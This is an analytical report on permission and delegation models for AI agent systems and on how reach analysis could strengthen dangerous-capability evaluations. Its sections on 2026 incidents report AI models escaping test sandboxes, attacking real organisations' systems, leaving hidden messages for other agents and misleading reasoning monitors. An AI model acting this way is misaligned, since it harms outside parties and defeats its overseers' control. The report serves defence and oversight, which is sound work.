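In Parisel's *influence graph*, the nodes are agents. An arrow from agent U to agent V requires two things:

- The agents can meet. Either U can write to a resource that V can read, or the two can send each other messages.
- The potential influence is at least a threshold θ. For a shared resource, the potential influence is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For messages, it is the largest distance between any action of U and any action of V.

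Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because an agent that only takes orders can still use its reply to mislead the agent that gave them.

An agent's *effective autonomy set* contains its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. ATAG's risk score counts an agent's links, whereas this set records what the agents at the other end can do. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

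1. No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy set are further apart than a budget τ.
2. The organisation has approved every arrow.
3. There is no *collusion*, which doesn't require any intent to collude. It exists if one agent can approve access that another uses, and either of them can influence the other. It also exists if influence connects agents whose effective sets include resources that the organisation wants to keep apart.

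Permissions are fixed during the analysis, so the undecidable question of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman doesn't arise. With n agents and at most m actions each, the influence calculation compares up to n(n − 1)m² pairs of actions, which Parisel states as O(n²m²). For 100 agents with 50 actions each, that is about 25 million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. Following the arrows takes up to n³ more steps. Checking the budget can take longer than either of these steps, because the published procedure compares every pair of actions in every effective set. If every agent could influence every other, that work would grow with n³m².

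### Ten agents and two limits

Parisel's example has ten invented agents and 18 resources in finance, engineering, compliance and legal departments. The threshold is 0.21875, which is 1.75 × 1/8, the distance between a highly sensitive resource in finance and one in engineering. The budget is 0.5. In the table, an agent's span is the largest distance between any two of its actions.

| Agents | Span from own permissions | Span with influence | Result |
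|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes audit evidence and reads legal holds | 0.875 | 0.875 | Over budget |
| One writes settlement notes and a corporate audit package; another reads build records | 0.875 and 0.219 | 0.875 and 0.219 | The writer is over budget |
| One writes a feed of rates; another reads a signing key | 0.055 and 0.219 | 0.219 and 0.219 | Both pass |
| One writes wire transfers and signing authorisations; another reads a release manifest | 0.055 and 0.219 | 0.219 and 0.219 | Collusion |
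| One requests a release; another decides on the request | 0.055 and 0.219 | 0.219 and 0.219 | Collusion |
| One reads a compliance bulletin | 0 | 0 | Passes |

In the last collusion case, the requesting agent writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads, so it can influence the decision on its own request. In the other case, an agent writes to a queue that authorises a second agent's access to the release manifest, and it can influence the second agent through the same queue. All four agents are within budget, so a review of one agent at a time would pass them.

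Both agents that exceed the budget do so with their own permissions. Influence raises the span of three other agents from 0.055 to 0.219, which is still below the budget of 0.5. The example therefore has no agent whose effective autonomy set puts it over the budget when its direct permissions do not. It also approves every arrow in advance and has no message channels or separated departments, so it doesn't illustrate those parts of the theory.

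Parisel states that a positive result marks a configuration for review and does not show that a harmful sequence would run. The agent that writes the rates and the one that reads the signing key share a queue, but the model does not show that data about rates ever affects the key. The connection is weaker still over several arrows, because each arrow may depend on a different shared resource. An edge in an attack graph has stated conditions and effects, as Parisel notes, whereas an arrow here summarises two agents' permissions. The model also leaves out time, conditional approvals and the order of events, so it can miss risks as well as exaggerate them.

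It misses some risks by design. Two resources in the finance department can be at most 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625, apart, so with the published threshold, two agents that work only in finance can never have an arrow between them, even if one approves the other's payments. Parisel leaves such cases to ordinary local controls. The build-log agent would probably pass too, since the log and the issue page would be at most 0.016 apart if they belonged to one project at depth three of the tree.

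### Authority that can only shrink

Muruaga's paper is about *delegation*, in which a user gives a task to an agent, which passes parts of it to other agents, and so on. Each agent's scope lists the resources and classes of data it may use, the kinds of action it may take, and the combinations of actions it is forbidden to take. When an agent delegates, a gateway outside the model calculates the new agent's scope. The gateway keeps only the permissions that are in both the delegating agent's scope and the new agent's role, and keeps every forbidden combination that is in either.

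The gateway also keeps a budget. Every resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and using the resource spends some of the budget. The *maximal blast radius* of the agent at position i in the chain is the set of resources r in its scope for which

blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − spent(i).

Muruaga proves that this set is always contained in the set for position i − 1. The scope can only narrow, the ceiling can only fall, and spending by earlier agents counts against each later agent's budget. So neither the list of permitted resources nor the remaining budget can grow from one position to the next.

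Muruaga gives five example scores: 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer record, 0.78 for sending an email outside the company and 0.88 for a production database. By default, each delegation multiplies the ceiling by 0.7. Suppose a user with a ceiling of 1 may use all five, and no one has used up any authority yet. The first agent's ceiling is 0.7, so it can use only the calendar and the document. The second agent's ceiling is 0.49, so it can use the same two. The third agent's is 0.343, so it can use only the calendar.

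The set lists each item an agent could use next, but the agent may not be able to use all of them. With 0.7 left, two shared documents are both in the set, but opening one leaves 0.3, which is too little to open the other. A monotonic attack graph can overstate reach in the same way.

The theorem assumes that every delegation narrows the scope or leaves it unchanged, that the gateway tracks spending along the whole chain, and that each resource has the same score for every agent. It also assumes that attackers cannot compromise or bypass the gateway. Given these assumptions, the result follows almost directly from the definitions. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), which limits an agent's authority to the overlap of all the scopes along a delegation path, describes such narrowing rules as established and does not claim them as a contribution. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that authority falls. If an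 administrator sets every role as wide as the one before and leaves the ceiling unchanged, the last agent can do as much as the first.

#### Influence through shared resources

The maximal blast radius counts only resources in an agent's own scope. If an agent with little authority writes to a file that a more powerful agent reads, the first agent's blast radius doesn't include the second agent's resources, and the theorem still holds. The same is true if a sub-agent sends a misleading answer to the agent that delegated to it, which usually has a wider scope. Parisel includes two-way channels to cover this case. Muruaga's statement that a compromised sub-agent's scope and budget limit the damage is therefore correct only for what the sub-agent does itself.

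The list of forbidden combinations closes part of this gap. The gateway checks each action against the history of the whole session, so if one agent reads a confidential document and another then tries to email an outsider, the gateway can block the email. But the history resets each session, so an agent could read the document in one session and send it in another. Muruaga's own tests confirm that the system allows this.

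An analyst can apply Parisel's method to a company's existing permissions without installing anything, but finding no problems does not guarantee that there are none. Muruaga's guarantee holds only where a gateway enforces the rules, and only for authority that agents delegate. A company could use Parisel's method to find agents that influence one another and Muruaga's to limit what each agent can do directly.

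### Which limits exist in practice

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviews 89 sources and rates ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. Two of the requirements bear directly on these measures. One is that authority must narrow with each delegation, as Muruaga's theorem assumes. The other is a limit on how much information an agent may accumulate for a given task. These are the ratings for seven of the families:

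| Mechanism | Narrows authority at each delegation | Limits accumulated information | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth and similar tokens, which let an app act for a user | None | None | In use |
| Rules based on roles or attributes | None | None | In use |
| Capabilities, credentials that carry their own limits | Complete | None | Some forms in use, but only a concept for whole agent systems |
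| Signed tokens tied to a single call | Substantial | None | Concept or prototype |
| Information-flow control, which tracks where data may go | Partial | Partial | Tested prototype |
| Records of what caused each action | None | Partial | Tested prototype |
| Sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer | None | None | In use |

"Complete" here means complete for the mechanism's intended purpose. A capability can restrict an agent to one folder, but not to whatever the user's request requires. Other work on delegation has the same difficulty. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme in which cryptography stops later agents from widening a permission, though a model may have chosen the original permission. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that what counts as a narrower scope still depends on the field of work. Three files are clearly fewer than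 ten, but it is less clear whether "prepare the report" is narrower than "check the figures". *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) finds that no widely deployed system completely solves delegation between autonomous agents.

The review also rates three complete set-ups: MCP servers with OAuth 2.1, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and a workflow between two companies. All three score "none" on narrowing. In Bedrock, for example, one agent calls another under permissions attached to its role rather than a reduced version of the authority the user delegated. Muruaga's theorem would therefore not apply to any of these set-ups without an additional gateway.

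All three also score "none" on accumulated information, and no family of mechanisms scores above "partial". The review calls this the least satisfied of its requirements. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts could work out relationships that none of the four sources discloses, even though each access is permitted. Neither of the two new measures closes this gap, because neither calculates what someone could infer from the data. Parisel limits how far apart an agent's permissions may be, and Muruaga limits a running total of resource scores.

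These ratings are judgements about the published literature. Two of the reviewers assigned them independently and at first disagreed on nine of 70. They rated the MCP and Amazon set-ups from specifications and documentation, and devised the workflow between companies as an illustration.

### How much depends on the analyst

The results in Parisel's example change sharply with the two limits. The published distances are enough to work out what other values would give:

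| Threshold θ | Budget τ | Agents over budget | Colluding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21875 (published) | 0.5 (published) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.22 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.21875 | 0.2 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.21875 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |

Raising the threshold by less than 1% removes both collusion cases, because the potential influence in each is exactly 0.21875. Lowering the multiplier for the most common sensitive labels from 1.75 to 1.74 instead would also remove them. The example exaggerates this problem, since Parisel set the threshold at exactly that distance, and distances in a real company would vary more. The results are less sensitive to the budget, as any value from 0.21875 up to just below 0.875 flags the same two agents. Parisel recommends that organisations record why they chose each limit, but the paper does not cover methods for checking the labels and other inputs.

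Muruaga's scores are also set by hand. The formula is

blast(r) = 0.4 × breadth + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity,

where breadth is the share of people and systems affected. By this formula, an outside email (0.78) is worse than access to a customer record (0.72). With equal weights the order reverses, to 0.73 and 0.77. An agent with 0.75 of its budget left could then send the email but not open the record, whereas with the default weights it could do only the opposite. The theorem holds either way, because it requires the scores to be consistent, not correct.

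The list of forbidden combinations matters even more. Muruaga tested it on InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 simulated attacks on agents, including 544 attempts to steal data. None of the 544 succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did when one pair of actions was missing from it. On another test set, 60 of 200 attacks designed to be stealthy got through because the software had labelled two kinds of data-export tool as only writing data. With the right label, an existing rule would have blocked them.

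*AuthorityLens* (2026) starts with an explicit list of outcomes chosen by the analyst, such as crediting compensation to a client's account, and finds the smallest groups of agents or people who could bring each one about. A member who can bring about an outcome alone has unilateral authority over it, while an outcome requires cooperation if every such group has at least two members. The paper uses a fixed list, and excludes any outcome not on it, because no finite assessment could cover everything a general-purpose system might affect.

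### Tests on benchmarks, none on working systems

Parisel's only evidence is the invented example. Parisel does not establish how often a flagged configuration would be a real problem, or how organisations should set the two limits.

Muruaga built a working gateway and tested it more widely. It gave the expected answer in all 99 invented delegation chains, each two to eight steps long. These tests check that the program follows the rules, but provide little evidence about whether the rules suit a real company.

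A more informative test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call itself. The test therefore measured what the agent was permitted to do rather than whether the model would have fallen for the attack, at least for attacks in the benchmark. Without the gateway, between 75% and 100% of attempts to send out data or money succeeded, depending on the domain and the type of attempt, and with the gateway none did. Across all 609 combinations of task and attack, 18 attacks still worked with the gateway in place. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same kind as one the task required, and in the other four, the list of forbidden combinations was missing the relevant pair.

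The gateway also made the agents less useful. In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused all actions that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve those actions. Muruaga alone designed the tests with adaptive attackers, without outside testers, and reports no data from a system in everyday use.

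Several of the mechanisms in the review have reached the same stage. For example, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) attached fixed security labels to agents, tools and databases in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* and evaluated the result on four benchmarks. Ortalo and colleagues and Dunagan and colleagues put their older measures to harder tests, using data from working networks.

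## What reach analysis could add to dangerous-capability evaluations, 2023 to 2026

Parisel and Muruaga wrote for organisations that run agents. Before a frontier model reaches those organisations, the company that trains it has to decide whether it is safe enough to keep training, give to staff or sell. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm.

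Shevlane and colleagues (2023) set out dangerous-capability evaluations in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and paired them with alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm. Their cautious rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. NetSPA is based on a similarly pessimistic assumption about attackers.

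### From a threat scenario to a threshold

Evaluators start with a threat scenario, such as a model that breaks into a company's network. They turn the scenario into tasks with checkable results, choose which tools the model gets, and run the model on the tasks. The developer then compares the results with a threshold and adds extra safeguards if the model crosses it.

Evaluators often test hacking with a *capture-the-flag challenge*. They invent a company, hide secret text (the flag) on a machine in a test network, and tell the model to retrieve it by any method. Anthropic began such tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It has since added others, including two that test whether a model can find previously unknown flaws. Outside firms build some of the test networks. Most have no internet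 connection, and the prompt tells the model so.

In these tests, the models run without the classifiers and monitoring that block hacking in Anthropic's products, because the aim is to measure the underlying model's abilities. The models keep their safety training, so a model that declines a task may score below its true ability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

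In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Because of that possibility, OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra's training and tests and monitored all use of Astra with tools. Such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol were both rated Critical for cybersecurity by 18 November.

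Other developers have similar documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, partly because new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account. OpenAI has two, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The latter covers models under the European Union's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for computing power, and may define catastrophic risk differently.

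OpenAI assigns its High and Critical ratings to a model, but the evidence for them comes from testing that model with particular tools in a particular environment. Customers will use it with other tools and in other environments.

### Capabilities and affordances

Sharkey and colleagues had addressed this gap in 2023. Their framework for auditing AI traces a system's effects back through its behaviour to its capabilities and propensities, and to its affordances, the resources and openings that its surroundings give it. They distinguish three kinds of capability:

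- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any affordances at all.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* add what it could do with affordances it could obtain.

If a model could browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is only an absolute capability. If the model can obtain a connection by itself, browsing is also a reachable capability. A model in cold storage has no contextual or reachable capabilities, however capable it would be once loaded.

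Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes affordances as defining which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express in its current situation. New affordances leave a system's absolute capabilities unchanged but can enlarge the other two sets. By contrast, while a model trains on a fixed collection of text, its absolute capabilities may grow enormously, but all it can do at the time is predict the next piece of text.

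Sharkey and colleagues list four things that determine a system's affordances: how widely people use it, which tools and interfaces it has, whether it learns while connected to the outside world, and what guardrails surround it. They recommend auditing every decision that would expand those affordances. They also argue that the usual distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it roughly tracks affordances, and that a system might have dangerous affordances during training. The incidents of 2026 support this argument because they happened during tests of models, several of which were unreleased.

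Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly estimate absolute capabilities. To estimate reachable capabilities from these, an analyst needs to know which affordances a system has and which of them lead to others. An attack graph can record this, although Sharkey and colleagues' definition of reachable capabilities doesn't depend on one.

### Tests that were not what they seemed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude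 read the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges built by the same outside firm. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's July report, neither company had noticed. None of the prompts listed which systems were part of the exercise.

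The only error was therefore about whether the test machines could connect to the internet. A graph based on the prompt would have ended at the edge of the test network, but the model could actually reach parts of the public internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had no prior information about, so even a careful list of likely targets would have omitted it.

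The false description also affected how the models behaved. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It did so because the company shared a name with the fictional target, and because it took the test network's access to the company as a sign of permission. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

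An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence to the contrary barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

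In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The incidents are strong evidence that a test environment can differ from its description for months without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence that a correct description would have prevented the harm. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took actions that nobody had authorised.

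OpenAI's July incident was different because its models used a previously unknown flaw to get out. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also left messages for one another on an internal service for software components. Parisel's influence graph would have an arrow for this channel, since one agent could write to a resource that another could read.

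OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get through these barriers. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it pauses the work and alerts security staff. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim that escape is impossible.

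### Where a graph could help

Checking that a test environment is sealed is now published practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to do the following:

- Verify before every evaluation that the only outside connection is to the model itself, unless the test needs internet access.
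- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for one outside the exercise.
- State what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
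- Monitor the run as it happens and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

The change in phrasing is small but sensible, because a wrong configuration would make the claim false but the instruction would still guide the model.

An attack graph of the test environment would list which machines can connect to each other, which services agents share and which credentials an agent could reach. No developer seems to have published such a graph, so this use is an inference from how attack graphs are used on computer networks. An escape attempt finds only the routes that the current model is capable of finding, and a graph could complement it because it might also show a route that the next model could use.

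#### Which chains to test

Evaluators can't try every sequence of tools, so they have to choose which ones to test. Published work in security testing uses graphs to make this choice. ChainFuzzer and AgentLens both trace routes first and then run the agent along them. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (June 2026) is a related aid for a different danger. It traces pathways from the use of AI in AI research towards a loss of control.

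The idea that graph methods could be applied to dangerous-capability evaluations is again an inference. Evaluators would take the outcome in their threat scenario, find the routes to it in a planned deployment, and build tasks from those routes. A model's single failure along a route would not show that it could never complete that route, since ChainFuzzer succeeded far more often once it revised its prompts.

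Reach analysis would have missed part of what went wrong in 2026. A graph of the real network could have shown the open connection, but not how a model would interpret conflicting signs about whether the exercise was simulated or real. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that had such conflicting signs and no solution within its scope.

#### From the test to the deployment

A test result is easier to interpret if its readers know how the model's access in the test differs from its access in use. OpenAI's three stages show how large the difference can be:

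| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | A much wider range of users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

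OpenAI describes the move from research to staff use as a large change in risk, and its published practice is to require a safety review before each move. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of every expansion of affordances. This report infers from the two that evaluators could calculate the reachable set before and after the move and examine what is new. For the build-log agent, the comparison would show that the leak becomes reachable when the agent starts work, because a test with only private projects has no public page.

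In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey agents that operate browsers, desktops and command lines. They argue that an agent's ability depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as its model, which is a reason to compare whole set-ups. A failure that appears while an agent is running may have begun when someone granted too broad a permission.

Agents can also have more access in research than in ordinary use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and that OpenAI cites such large set-ups as one reason for strict controls. If each agent had 50 possible actions, Parisel's method would compare about 250 billion pairs of actions. Analysts could probably avoid most of that work by grouping agents with identical permissions, as NetSPA does with machines.

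#### As part of a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urges developers to start writing and sharing safety cases and to commit to using them in deployment decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities make it harder to analyse AI with the rigour used in aviation or nuclear power.

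Safety cases for frontier AI are a published proposal with some early practice behind it. A natural inference is that reach analysis should form part of a safety case. For example, a developer might argue that a model in training cannot reach the internet. A logical attack graph would list every known route and the barrier that closes it, and a reviewer could then ask for evidence about each barrier. The argument would still depend on the graph being complete, which can't be established from the graph itself.

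### When almost everything is reachable

An agent that can run commands and use the internet can attempt almost anything a person with a computer can. Chen and colleagues note that a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the operating system, usually carries direct authority over files, networks or processes. The reachable set of any such agent is close to everything, so measuring it does not help compare powerful agents.

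But an analysis that finds a great deal within reach can still show what to change. Almost every machine that Dunagan and colleagues sampled led to more than 1,000 others, yet their graph was useful because it showed which permissions to remove. Their administrators could edit the whole network, however, and nobody can edit the whole public internet. If an agent has a shell, the operator has to set limits at the boundary, by restricting the account that runs the commands and the addresses the machine may contact. A reach analysis can compare those restrictions. If the operator restricts neither, the analysis has little more to add, and capability tests become the better guide.

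Those tests go out of date quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR puts the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for current public models on newer, harder tasks. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

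Suppose one step on a route takes a skilled person ten hours. In March 2025, an analyst could reasonably have labeled it permitted but infeasible. By late 2026, that label would be hard to defend, even though no permission had changed. METR's time horizon is only a rough guide to steps in an attack, because its tasks are mostly software work. The horizon is also the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success on one attempt. With two independent attempts at a task of that length, the agent would succeed at least once 75% of the time.

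A reach analysis can keep its map of permissions from one model to the next, but any weights for effort or probability must be measured again for each model. A developer who deletes difficult steps to make the graph smaller may soon have to put them back, because later models may be able to complete them.

### Flaws that no rule lists

MulVAL and ATAG derive attacks from recorded flaws, but a capable model may find an unrecorded one. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Attack steps that use a known flaw may therefore have become feasible faster than steps that need a new one.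 But in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

Network researchers allow for unknown flaws by adding hypothetical ones and checking what becomes reachable, as in *k*-zero-day safety. OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself open the internet or other internal networks. That amounts to requiring that *k*, the minimum number of unknown flaws an attacker would need, be at least 2.

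The requirement is a good one, but it offers less protection as models improve. A count of two unknown flaws meant more when finding one took an expert months, and the score doesn't measure how long the search takes. Analysts can also add imaginary flaws only to parts they have included in the graph. If a graph had shown the component service at OpenAI only as a supplier of software, adding imaginary flaws would not have revealed that agents could use it to talk to one another. A graph based on who can read and write each resource is more likely to include such a channel, but it will also include many arrows that don't matter.

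### Wrong settings and false comfort

The incidents support this objection more than any other. Everyone involved in Anthropic's tests had a written statement that there was no internet access, and a graph built on that statement would have made the error look more authoritative. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations in August, it found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandboxing tools. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems.

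OpenAI had a similar experience after tightening its controls. On 20 September 2026, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person started investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

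Part of the answer is to build the graph from observed machine behavior instead of documentation. Compass Security found unlisted permissions by trying them, and Dunagan and colleagues used records of real logins. Anthropic's requirement to verify isolation before every run applies the same principle to tests of models.

An analyst can also use a graph to find which facts most need checking, by changing one fact and rerunning the analysis to see how much more becomes reachable. In Anthropic's tests, changing "no outside connection" would have made the public internet reachable, with no second barrier in the way. That result would have been a reason to test the connection and to add another barrier. This use is an inference, and it works only for facts that someone has thought to write down. A developer who used the graph instead of testing would be worse off than one who had no graph.

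### The same access, different models

Reach analysis doesn't measure propensity, and 2026 evidence shows that propensity can vary widely between models. Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulated task was the same for all three, so an analysis of permissions would have given them the same result.

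A company choosing between these models should care about that difference but be less confident about the exact rates. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Anthropic's pre-release checks had also failed to reveal misalignment this severe. If a propensity estimate can be that wrong, a developer has reason to limit what a model could do, which requires knowing what the model can reach.

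Safeguards outside the model can also fail. Anthropic tested whether its current safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitors to the same conclusion. Before marking a route as closed because it is monitored, an analyst should therefore check whether the agent could influence the monitor.

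Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation would have prevented them despite the models' recklessness, because none of the models had to break out of anything. It might not have contained a model that could find its own way out, as OpenAI's did.
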